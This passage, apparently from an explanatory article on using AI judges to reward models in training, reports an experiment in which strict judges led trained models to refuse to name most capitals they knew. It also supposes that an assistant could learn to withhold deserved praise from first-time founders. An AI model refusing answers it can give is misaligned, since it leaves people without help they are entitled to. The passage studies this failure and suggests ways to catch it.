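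A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. The vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two trained models refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. Dropping the judge and rewarding each model for matching the answer in most of its own earlier attempts worked almost as well as using an answer key. But this method suits questions with short answers, not tasks such as commenting on a business plan, where responses rarely match word for word.

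A strict judge of praise might do similar harm. If it rejected deserved compliments on plans by first-time founders, the assistant could learn to withhold praise from all such plans, even excellent ones. Yue and Vance didn't test open-ended writing, so this is a guess, but their advice to check judges before training applies here too. A developer could give the judge accurate comments on sound plans, some full of praise and some plainly worded, and count the rejections separately for each kind of plan and author. After training, the developer should break down the assistant's replies in the same way, because in the experiment with capitals the overall rates of accuracy and refusal didn't reveal that a whole category was missing.
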